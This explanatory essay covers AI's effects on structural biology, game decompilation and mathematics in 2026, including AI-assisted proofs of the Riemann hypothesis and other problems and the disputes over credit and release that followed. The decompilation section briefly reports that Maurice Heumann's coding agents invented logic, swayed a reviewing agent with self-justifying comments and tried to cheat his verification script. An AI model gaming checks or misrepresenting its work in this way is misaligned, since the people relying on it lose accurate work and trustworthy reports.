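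AlphaFold also created work for other biologists. Only 8% of the roughly 570,000 proteins in a curated database had an experimental structure before 2021, so the predictions told researchers much more about the other 92%. In *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (NBER, 2026), Hill and Stein left out papers that reported structures and found that work on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25% relative to the rest, and by more than 35% by 2024. In one case, a predicted structure led the biochemist Andrea Pauli's team to suspect that three proteins on sperm cells join up to recognise an egg, and the team then ran experiments to confirm it. Early-stage drug testing showed no similar shift towards the newly predicted proteins.

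Unlike the evidence above, Innovation Growth Lab's *AI in Science* compares researchers who build on AlphaFold 2 with typical structural biologists and with researchers who took up other prominent new methods. The summary report, Innovation Growth Lab (2025), estimates that the AlphaFold group submitted experimental structures at a 45 to 49% higher rate. Their structures were more unusual but less sharply resolved.

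That gap is probably larger than AlphaFold's own effect. Researchers chose whether to use the program, and Hill and Stein cite work by Yu (2026) showing that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt it, so many users might have been ahead without it. A large boost to so many users would also be hard to reconcile with the nearly flat total. Google DeepMind supported the study, but the lab kept control of the methods and the report, and describes the findings as not conclusive.

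### Rebuilding the source code of games

Programmers write a game in a language such as C, and software called a compiler turns their source code into machine code, the bytes that a console runs. Players normally get only the machine code. For years, volunteers have worked backwards from it to recover readable source code, so they can study how a game works, fix it, extend it or move it to new hardware.

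The strictest form of game decompilation is matching decompilation, in which a volunteer works out what one function of the game does and writes C code that the original compiler turns into exactly the same bytes. Code that behaves correctly can still fail to match, because two versions of a loop can give identical results but store a number in different places inside the processor, which changes the bytes. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a further standard, that the code should look like something a developer of the period would plausibly have written. A professional programmer working on the *Vagrant Story* decompilation told Read Only Memo that even he found the work hard to learn and the documentation sometimes cryptic.

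Game decompilation is ideal for AI because of the same byte comparison that made it so fussy for people. A language model may write code that looks right but isn't, but a computer can compile each attempt and reject a wrong one within moments. Tom's Hardware's *Why native PC ports of console games are suddenly everywhere* explains that the agents can keep trying until the bytes match.

Maurice Heumann's reconstruction of *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*, a 2009 shooter, depended heavily on an objective check of the code his AI agents wrote. For the first month, the agents' code was very readable, but its logic was often invented or missing. A second agent reviewed the code, but it had no objective standard to apply and was swayed by the comments in which the first agents justified their changes. Heumann tried to salvage the month's work, which took longer than starting again would have, and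 wrote a script that compared every function with the original. The agents tried to cheat the script, so he tightened it. After three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*, 99% of the functions were present and 83% matched the original. He put the cost at about €1,200 in subscriptions, compared with at least $200,000 at pay-per-use prices.

Volunteers began decompiling *Super Smash Bros. Melee*, a 2001 fighting game, in July 2020 and finished in September 2026 with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to PlayGround.ru's *Исходный код культового файтинга Super Smash Bros. Melee полностью декомпилировали*, a developer known as banteg said Astra did in a day what had taken specialists months.

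### The closure of decomp.dev

Luke Street, who goes by "encounter" online, started the website decomp.dev in 2024 to track these projects. Each project had a page showing what percentage of the game its volunteers had matched. In October 2026 Street announced that the site would wind down. According to Tom's Hardware's *Game decompilation hub freezes leaderboard*, existing projects can keep reporting their progress, but no new ones can join, and the public index and leaderboard will close on a date Street has not set.

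Street's announcement accepts that AI can speed up decompilation significantly when people guide it and review the code. He objects to users who copied unfinished projects and "finished" them with AI, sometimes against the wishes of the people who had started them, and who rushed out barely working PC versions before the volunteers could release their own. GamesRadar+'s *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken* quotes him saying the percentages were fun to watch "when every fraction of a percent took real human effort", before anyone with an AI subscription could raise them.

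Street could close his scoreboard, but he could not stop the copying, because the projects were open source. He also declined to ban AI-assisted projects, reasoning that one hobbyist could not judge hundreds of them. Companies had more power. The copyright owner got one of Heumann's videos disabled by reporting it. Tom's Guide's *Claude rejects requests for AI video game clones* reports that Anthropic later added an instruction to its coding agent that steers it away from recreating specific existing games. Hobbyists who rely on such an agent now need the tolerance of both the game's copyright owner and the company that owns the agent.

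Some volunteers say they will carry on by hand. The developers behind well-regarded PC versions of *Zelda* and *Banjo-Kazooie* games had publicly said they wanted to make *Banjo-Tooie* next before someone else released a largely AI-written version built on their tools. Dario, one of the original developers, told followers that the team would never use AI and would take as long as a polished version needed. He was also angry, and in GamesRadar+'s *Zelda and Banjo PC port devs slam new vibe-coded Banjo-Tooie recompilation* he calls the use of their research "just disrespectful". Their hobby is related to decompilation and the grievance is the same, though their projects translate machine code automatically instead of recovering the source.

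Street says the motive is curiosity. "We love these games and want to understand how they work," he wrote, a passage VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* also quotes. AI doesn't prevent anyone from doing that, and he says the extra attention brought in some newcomers who sincerely want to learn. But joining a project may be getting harder. Time Extension's *This Sucks Ass* (2026) quotes the journalist Wes Fenlon, who argues that people are less willing, and sometimes less able, to contribute to code that an AI wrote and its owner doesn't fully understand.

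All of this evidence comes from a few outspoken developers within months of the change. Nobody has counted how many volunteers have quit, and people who still enjoy a hobby rarely say so publicly.

### Why some people stayed

The best explanation for who stayed is whether automation left a complementary task, one that becomes more useful as the machine's output becomes easier to produce. Fast arithmetic was useful only if someone told the machine what to calculate, so programmers were in demand. Readily available structure predictions gave experimenters starting points for unfamiliar proteins and gave other biologists new ideas to test. Economists have formal models of this, in which the steps that machines can't do limit the whole process.

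People whose work is automated can move to a new task much more easily when it is close to the old one. A structural biologist could start using AlphaFold and keep working in the same laboratory with the same X-ray source. A human computer had to learn a new job, and an employer had to pick her for it. Complementary work kept people in computing, but it did little for any human computer who wasn't one of the six chosen.

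If people stayed because their work complemented the machine's, they should have moved towards the tasks it did badly. Checking for that shift is a fairer test than identifying a complementary task afterwards, which is easy to do. The evidence from structural biology is mixed. Hill and Stein found almost no overall shift towards proteins that AlphaFold predicts with low confidence, but a study they cite by Qian (2026) found that researchers moved away from the best-predicted proteins within narrow classes. The change in starting structures is stronger evidence that the work was complementary, because it shows experimenters using the predictions in their own work.

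Game decompilation also had complementary tasks, since somebody still had to direct the agents, review their code and make it readable. But while a laboratory could pay a human computer to retrain as a programmer, nobody was paying the volunteers, and many of them had not signed up to review a machine's output. Part of their reward was making something that did not exist yet. A chess player who loses to an engine can start another game, but a game's source code needs matching only once, and once someone has done it, nobody else can be the first. Volunteers can still redo the work for practice or read the finished code to learn how the game works.

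Complementary tasks can also disappear quickly. The women who moved from calculating to programming could build whole careers on it. Street recalls that in early 2026 the leading models still needed so much expensive human clean-up that they were hardly worth using for decompilation. By September one of them was helping to finish *Melee*.

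## What mathematicians do when AI proves the theorems

In 2026 AI systems found the first proofs of many theorems that people had wanted to prove for decades, and in November one of these systems, working with a mathematician, proved the most famous of all. Mathematicians who mainly wanted to be first have lost a great deal, because a theorem can have only one first proof. Those who wanted to know why the theorems are true have lost much less, and they now have an enormous amount to read.

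### Six months of results

The run began on 20 May, when OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the unit distance conjecture of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. That was exactly six months before the Riemann proof, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* dots on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős believed that this number could grow only slightly faster than *n*, but the model found arrangements in which it grows faster than he thought possible. The Canadian mathematician Jacob Tsimerman said he would have accepted the answer into any journal "without hesitation", according to The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken*.

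- 19 July: Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that Claude had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. This 1939 conjecture held that if a set of polynomial formulas passes a certain test from calculus, other polynomial formulas can undo it. Others had verified the counterexample by the next morning, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*.
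- 1 August: OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems, at a cost of roughly $2,000 each. As Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, points out, that is the price of a success and leaves out any failed attempts.
- 10 August: Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described a partial result related to the Riemann hypothesis. A model found it after a member of staff told it to attack the whole problem.
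- 23 August: Alpöge, again with Claude, announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, which roughly means that calculus with complex numbers works consistently all over it.
- September: OpenAI solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. One mathematician compared the result to Deep Blue's win over Kasparov, as Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reported.
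- 6 October: OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the full one. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* that he had never expected to see it in his lifetime. Later that month OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once.
- 20 November: Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

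### Who did what in the Riemann proof

Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers *s*. The hypothesis is that the function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at points whose real part is 1/2. These zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates how many primes lie below *x*, and the hypothesis guarantees that its error never grows much faster than √*x*. Below a million million there are about 37.6 billion primes, and the formula is off by only about 38,000.

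Alpöge had long prepared for this problem. When he graduated from Harvard in 2014, he told a Turkish television channel that solving it was his dream, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. He started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a similar statement in a simpler setting.

Stepanov wanted to prove an upper limit on the number of solutions an equation can have. He built a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution, as x² does at x = 0. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repeats. If each of *N* solutions is a zero *m* times over, then *mN* ≤ *d*, so *N* is at most *d*/*m*. Stepanov showed that the zeros repeat by differentiating the polynomial, which can't be done with a whole number.

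*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes at length from Alpöge's four-page note on how he and Claude got round this. Alpöge had them combine two ideas that worked in a toy version of the problem, and he steered Claude to a similar situation in the real one. In place of repeated zeros, they used a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude worked out that, for a sum over the whole numbers up to *X*, the chain needed √*X* links. Alpöge thought this step would make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs. He writes that there were tens of such moments and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

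Alpöge chose the approach and recognised which simple case to copy, and Claude found many of the steps that made it work. He admits in a footnote that he is not yet an expert in Claude's parts. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that his description of them relies on a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense". This is all his own account, and he has some reason to be generous to Claude because he works for the company that sells it, but he is unlikely to have invented the admission that he doesn't follow his own proof.

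It's hard to say how much his guidance mattered. In August, the Anthropic employee who told Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis, and then mostly told it to keep going, got only the partial result. That suggests expert direction helped a lot. But the two attempts aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's October announcement came between them and Alpöge's own timeline starts with it. Some commentators now speak of "centaur science", though in centaur chess the person's contribution eventually shrank to almost nothing.

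At least one person was working on the same problem without AI. Hours after Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a draft proof of about 900 pages by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. Masullo says the draft is far from ready.

### Seventeen million lines of Lean

Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean rather than an ordinary written proof. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument against basic axioms. A small program called a kernel does the checking. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that several versions of the kernel exist in different programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Lean cannot check whether the statement at the top of the file is really the Riemann hypothesis, so two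 separate tools compared it with the version in Mathlib, the Lean community's shared library of mathematics. On 21 November the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof, in a text that Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reproduces.

Reading the code at one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take more than 20 working years. Only one of its 175,188 files contained comments, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. The final argument took up 6.6% of the code, and the rest built the mathematical tools it used.

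The length is a poor guide to the difficulty of the ideas. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 129 pages long, and TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that Claude's translation of it into Lean is 13 million lines long. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge apologised and said he had been joking when he wrote that a written version of his proof would exceed 250,000 pages. Many outlets had repeated the claim.

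Checking and understanding used to go together, because a referee had to follow a proof closely to trust it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* notes that this could take months or years. Lean can check a proof without a person having to follow it. The Riemann hypothesis is now a verified finding, which people have confirmed by accepted methods, but not yet an understood finding, which people can also explain, defend and contest. In early December, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said he was "super excited" that the problem was solved and noted that no human yet fully understood the proof, as quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem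 in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

### What mathematicians expected in July

Tsimerman received a Fields Medal, perhaps the most prestigious prize in mathematics, at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia. He announced at the winners' press conference on 23 July that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He told the reporter for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* that AI would very shortly be "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do". He did not expect the profession to survive in its present form.

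Yu Deng of the University of Chicago, who won a Fields Medal at the same congress, disagreed. He expected people to supply new theories and frameworks while AI handled technical details. As AI improved, mathematicians would count more of the work as details. Many of the more than 20 mathematicians the reporter interviewed held similar views. Roughly the same thing happened with calculators and computer algebra, and Jordan Ellenberg predicted in a 2014 book that mathematicians would respond to smarter machines by reclassifying research as "computation".

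Their own use of AI matched Deng's account. They most commonly used it to find techniques in unfamiliar areas. Alonso Castillo-Ramirez had ChatGPT construct an example he needed as one part of a larger project. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, pays $200 a month for OpenAI's Codex and uses it to search the literature, fill gaps in proofs and review his drafts. He starts with his own picture of a project and wants the AI to work on his ideas "rather than replace my own ideas".

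The two camps mainly disagree about theory-building, which means inventing new definitions and frameworks. Several interviewees thought AI would be bad at it. Tsimerman replied that people had wrongly said the same about competition problems, and then about research problems.

Events since July have favoured Tsimerman on solving problems. Deng's prediction is harder to test, because almost no result could refute it if mathematicians can reclassify anything a machine does as a detail. The Riemann proof partly fits the prediction. Alpöge contributed the opening idea, but he says the steps Claude found were much more than details. Some evidence still supports Deng on theory-building. One of OpenAI's ten August results was the first non-sofic group, an infinite structure that no finite one can approximate. The result connected earlier papers by Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom, who quickly simplified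 and extended it. Thom told The Washington Post that the new concepts had come from people working on the proof.

The sample may also be unrepresentative, because people who travel to a congress tend to have careers that are going well. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon said that younger mathematicians were generally more anxious.

Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto became more pessimistic during the year. In the spring he said he expected to be doing the best work of his life in five years. By August he had conceded a major bet about what AI could do in mathematics and was giving a talk called "The End of Mathematics" to about 40 people at OpenAI's offices. His worst case was a world in which nobody had a reason to keep human experts around. He thinks this is unlikely but wants the profession to act.

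### Thurston's account of proof

Many mathematicians answer the pessimists by saying that proving theorems was never the goal of mathematics. The best-known version of this argument comes from William Thurston, an American who won a Fields Medal in 1982. In a 1994 essay, he asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, rather than how they prove theorems. Collas quotes his answer, "What we are producing is human understanding", and his comparison of counting theorems to printing out the first 10,000 primes.

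Thurston had learned this partly from a mistake. As a young man he proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, and wrote them up in a form that few people could absorb. Even without AI, he was proving theorems faster than others could understand them. Others concluded that he was finishing off the subject, and many left it within a couple of years, although plenty remained to be done. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces he put much more effort into explaining his methods, and the field grew.

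Collas, building on Thurston, describes understanding as the product of mathematical work and theorems as the "residue". Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University makes the same point in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. He says that if Moses came down the mountain with a tablet that read "Cancer can be cured", you would want to learn something from the answer.

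The profession has not always acted as if it agreed with Thurston. Universities mostly hired and promoted people for proving theorems, and Collas concedes that funders paid for mathematics as though theorems were the product. The argument explains why someone might go on studying mathematics, but it does not address whether anyone should insist on human understanding in science generally.

### Digesting machine proofs

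If understanding is the aim, the new proofs have created a lot of work. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, calls this work digestion. According to Nautilus (2026), he means absorbing a proof, simplifying it and putting it in context. Kun and Thom did this for the non-sofic group. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard helped prepare a human-written version of the unit distance result.

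Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has written a 15-step outline of the Riemann proof's main argument. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* explains one of the proof's central ideas, and a reader can learn more from that explanation than from a million lines of code. The idea is to build objects that are highly divisible but cannot be very large. A whole number divisible by 1,000 must be either zero or at least 1,000 in size, so the two properties conflict, and this conflict helps produce the bound on the primes.

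AI is already very good at simplifying proofs. Volunteers using automated tools to delete unused code from Alpöge's files could remove only about 8%, and their version never compiled. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two shorter versions, one of about 76,000 lines, 99.6% shorter than the original, and a more readable one of about 300,000 lines. Claude wrote all the code and documentation, with people giving direction. It unrolled the definitions into one long argument, looked for shortcuts across the old file boundaries and replaced some sections with new reasoning. Lean could check every attempt.

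An explanation has no such test, because it works only if a reader understands it. Wood said in August that the top models overexplain the easy parts of an argument and hurry through the hard ones. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that the nearly 100-page paper on the six-sphere, written with Claude, was very poorly written. Two attempts to put the whole Riemann proof into ordinary mathematical language, both with a lot of help from AI, run to 1,687 and 1,155 pages. Rubinstein also used Claude, Codex and Gemini for a more selective account, which had reached 265 pages by 22 November and was still missing several proofs.

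AI models' poor exposition looks like a temporary weakness. Models have improved quickly at harder tasks, and mathematicians can show them examples of good explanations. If models become excellent teachers, people will no longer need to write the explanations, but anyone who wants to understand a proof of the Riemann hypothesis will still have to study it, because a machine can't do that for them. Mathematicians would still have plenty to learn, though a profession that mainly involved reading proofs would be quite different from the present one.

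Further progress may not require people to understand the proofs they already have. Nine days after Alpöge's release, when nobody fully understood the original, the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to a wider family of zeta functions, in a formal proof that takes three outside results as given. Nautilus argues, however, that people can't apply mathematics if they don't know why it works.

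People can also lose the race to digest a proof. ITHome quotes an online commenter, jychang, who was using a $100 ChatGPT plan to write a short version of the Riemann proof. They were about 70% done when Anthropic, with far more computing power, published its own short version.

### The Harvard recommendations

In October 2026, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard for two days to discuss how the profession should adapt to AI. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) acknowledges that proving theorems has been the main measure of achievement for decades and recommends changing that.

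The report asks departments to give less weight to the first proof of a result when they evaluate mathematicians, especially if AI tools could produce the argument with little effort. It says they should credit good questions and conjectures, clear exposition, work on formal proofs, and turning a verified AI proof of an important result into readable mathematics. Someone who independently proves a theorem, or makes real progress towards it, should also get credit even if an AI system got there too.

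The report suggests that hiring should still put deep expertise first, but that applicants could show it in new ways, such as explanatory videos or statements about how they communicate. It also suggests that departments might, for now, accept research statements that don't include future plans. This would be a big change, since those plans used to be central to a young mathematician's application. Presumably the participants thought it was too hard to plan several years of work that an AI model may soon finish.

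The report lists training and funding for doctoral students among its top priorities and recommends that graduate admissions recognise the broader range of work. An earlier summit in September dealt specifically with doctoral education. Formal proof should supplement ordinary practice, and experts in each subject should guide the construction and upkeep of reusable libraries. These libraries matter because, as the Riemann code shows, a correct proof can be almost useless to the next person if nobody has organised the pieces. Authors remain responsible for their claims, even those a computer has checked.

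These proposals follow Thurston closely, but exposition is harder to judge than theorems. Departments adopted theorems as a measure partly because a theorem is easy to recognise. A candidate can also get an AI model to write the exposition. A committee may end up asking people to explain mathematics at a blackboard, which takes much longer than counting papers. The report warns that the changes it proposes may temporarily put more work on faculty.

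### Students and the loss of discovery

Litt and Kirwin Hampshire used almost the same thought experiment in 2026 and reached opposite conclusions. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes an essay in which Litt imagined a library that contains every possible proof. Mathematicians who walked in could never prove anything new, but he thought they would be "unbelievably excited" and start reading, because their job is to understand things. Hampshire asked whether authors would keep writing if the Library of Babel, the fictional library that holds every possible book, existed. Hampshire sees learning mathematics as closely tied to discovering and creating it, and Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes* quotes him describing the new results as a "profound spiritual crisis".

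Thurston's argument is little comfort to someone like Hampshire, who could still understand mathematics but would no longer expect to discover any of it first. Many people put up with years of difficult training because they hoped to add something of their own.

Advisers traditionally gave doctoral students problems that were new but manageable, so that they could learn to do research by solving them. AI can now solve many of these problems. Nautilus reports that many mathematicians want doctoral programmes to require students to understand a solution and explain it to others, as well as find one. Tasmin Chu, a doctoral student in mathematics, has called on mathematicians to refuse to work with AI companies and to preserve the way they do research now. The Harvard report takes a milder position, recommending that the field keep some ways of contributing that don't depend on AI.

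These are the views of a few people who chose to speak publicly, so they can't show how many students feel the same. Enrolment figures for autumn 2026 would not show this either, because most of that year's new doctoral students applied the previous winter, before the unit distance result. Students who start in autumn 2027 will be the first to have chosen mathematics after AI proved the Riemann hypothesis.

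## Who decides how AI-produced mathematics is released

Whoever owns an AI system decides when to release its proofs and what to include, and nobody else can study a proof until it is released. Mathematicians used to make these decisions about their own work. They posted a paper when they thought it was ready, explained it in talks and sent it to a journal. In 2026 companies held many of the most important new results, and mathematicians tried to influence those companies with declarations, advice and a boycott.

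### The Leiden Declaration

About 60 researchers met at Leiden University in September 2025 to discuss the mechanization of mathematics. A working group of 16 then spent eight months on the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026) and published it on 2 June. The International Mathematical Union, the discipline's world body, endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed.

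The working group names five values it wants to preserve. A proof should make its conclusion certain and explain why it is true. Named authors should take credit for a result and answer for its mistakes. Anyone should in principle be able to follow an argument without proprietary knowledge or equipment. Mathematicians should judge work by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance, and they should choose their own questions.

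One of the group's main complaints is that companies publicise results through press releases and blog posts, often with no research paper, before other mathematicians can evaluate the claims. News coverage then tends to exaggerate what the software did and neglect the earlier human work. The group also fears that researchers will come to favour questions because they suit automated methods.

The group asks funders and professional bodies to insist on peer-reviewed publication, support research laboratories that are financially independent of industry, and provide legal help to academics who negotiate with companies. It asks governments to regulate the AI industry, strengthen authors' legal protections and pay for public computing infrastructure. It also asks companies that work with mathematicians to meet the standards mathematicians expect of each other, and to let their staff speak openly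 about company policy.

The group concedes that mathematicians have a recognised voice in universities and public policy but no comparable role in corporate decisions. Funders can attach conditions to grants, but they could not influence OpenAI this way because it was not applying for a grant.

### Credit for the August results

OpenAI's release of ten results two months later was an early test of the declaration's values. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of the tokens (the units of text a model processes) for all ten solutions at roughly $2,000. Staff prepared the manuscripts with help from the model that had found the proofs, and the model then translated every argument into Lean.

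OpenAI originally wrote in its announcement that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University disagreed. He said the proof of one of the ten results, an improved limit on how tightly balls can fit together in spaces of very many dimensions, depended on an argument he and a collaborator had published in 2016. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, he accused OpenAI of plagiarism. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge found that the key step in the non-sofic group result combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI corrected the announcement and promised small updates to the paper.

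Miller thought the neglect of earlier work was deliberate. Fournier-Facio said OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit the ideas in the paper, and he blamed the company's publicity. The published evidence fits Fournier-Facio's account at least as well as Miller's, because a model can reproduce an argument without anyone on the staff recognising it. Miller's missing credit is the same problem whichever account is right.

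OpenAI and the Leiden group also disagree about authorship. The group wants credit and responsibility to stay with people. OpenAI takes responsibility for the correctness of the proofs but says that naming a human author for a proof generated entirely by AI would be misleading. OpenAI is right that such a byline would be false. But taking responsibility for correctness doesn't address Miller's complaint, because he did not say the proof was wrong. Lean can't settle his complaint either, since it checks whether a step is valid, not who thought of it first.

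### Two different proofs of Navier–Stokes

The next dispute was about how OpenAI came to work on the Navier–Stokes problem. The company announced its solution on 8 September. Thousands of agents had worked on it in parallel for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. Formalization and verification took another 17 hours, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

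Hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had released their own work on related equations, done with Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up the problem after hearing about their research and copying their unusual approach. He also said the company had pressed him not to credit Alpöge, according to Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*. OpenAI denied having had access to their work.

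Both sides agree that OpenAI was reacting to news about a rival. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI says it used its model on the Millennium Prize Problems, and spent millions of dollars of computing power on them, only after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one. The two sides disagree about whether OpenAI also obtained the rival's ideas, and outsiders can't tell without records that OpenAI holds.

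The proof came with a Lean formalization, so mathematicians knew that it was worth studying. On 6 October, Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and colleagues published a study showing that the Lean code did not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, but a different one from the text's. OpenAI said its models might have come up with two distinct proofs.

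A much simpler theorem shows how this can happen. Suppose a paper claims that the whole numbers from 1 to *n* add up to *n*(*n* + 1)/2. The text pairs the first number with the last, the second with the second-to-last, and so on. Each of the *n*/2 pairs adds up to *n* + 1, which gives the formula. This works when *n* is 10, but when *n* is 9 the middle number has no partner, and the text doesn't cover that case.

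The Lean file beside the paper proves the formula another way. It checks that the formula holds for *n* = 1. Then it adds *n* + 1 to *n*(*n* + 1)/2 and gets (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/2, which is the same formula with *n* + 1 in place of *n*. Lean accepts the file, and the theorem is true for every *n*. But Lean checks only the file, so the gap in the paper's text remains.

Someone who wants to rely on the theorem only has to check that the formal statement is the right one, which can be quick. For the August results, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that OpenAI supplied a list of twelve formal statements, which a reader can check instead of 249 pages of argument. Learning the proof also requires knowing that the text is sound, which means comparing it with the code step by step. The mismatch therefore did little to undermine the Navier–Stokes solution as a verified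 result, but it made the solution harder for people to understand.

### The letter from 25 Fields medallists

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields Medalists published an open letter. The full text is in Tao (2026), *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Terence Tao, James Maynard and Yu Deng signed it, and more than 8,000 other people later added their names.

The medallists' main argument is that solving a famous problem used to require a new idea, so a solution was a reliable sign that somebody had one. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the idea until it could go into a textbook. If an AI company uses famous problems to test its models, it can collect the solutions without anyone doing this later work. The medallists worry that large numbers of true-or-false answers could even end fertile areas of research.

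The letter asks mathematicians, companies and society to address these issues urgently, but it doesn't call for anything specific, such as a pause or a rule about publication. OpenAI could agree with most of the letter and still have acted as it did.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted that the objections would age badly. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that mathematicians have changed their idea of understanding before, as when they came to accept proofs that relied on computers. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. A proof from an AI system may likewise need many mathematicians to interpret it together.

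This is a good reply to anyone who thinks one person must be able to understand a whole proof, but a less good one to the medallists, who were complaining mostly about haste. The classification took decades, so specialists had time to absorb each part, whereas OpenAI went from problem to verified proof in under five days.

### An advisory group without a veto

OpenAI responded to the letter by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. The mathematicians decided, with the company's agreement, to set up an independent group instead, and they invited others to join. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) has nine members, including the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts it.

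Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, says that the group is independent. Members receive no money and have signed nothing that restricts what they say, apart from ordinary confidentiality. He acknowledges that AI companies can ignore the group's advice or use it for publicity. He joined anyway because he thought mathematicians could hardly complain about bad scholarship if they refused to say how to do better. A reader, Jerome Buzzi, replied that a company with any interest in academic standards could simply have hired mathematicians to help it meet them.

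AGMAI's first task was urgent because OpenAI had announced in September that its model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, without saying which ones. The group asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received over 600 replies. On 29 September it published its advice, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which it says a clear plurality of respondents supported. Respondents chose to take part, so the consultation does not measure opinion across the profession.

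AGMAI asks companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that outsiders can't use. The rest of the document covers what they should do if they continue. If a mathematician fully understands a result, that person should post a paper, submit it to a journal and give talks as usual. If nobody understands it, the company should publish it promptly with substantial supporting information, then pay for the work of understanding it. Under AGMAI's proposal, mathematicians would direct that work and existing nonprofit institutions would decide who gets the money.

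### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI published the results a week later, on 6 October, as 722 manuscripts in 372 "families". Each family groups a main result with companion arguments, consequences or alternative proofs. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers*, reports that the company had given its unreleased model about 4,000 problems, or roughly eleven for every family published. This is a rough success rate, because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says an average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer service.

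Reports differ on how much of the release OpenAI had formalized in Lean. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) says many results had no Lean version, and a second Infobae article gives a figure of about 42% of the main results, taken from OpenAI's repository. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counts 127 solved problems with Lean code, which would be 34% of the families. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics* gives 300 results, or 42% of the manuscripts. The reporters were probably counting different things, but on any of these counts, Lean had checked less than half of the release.

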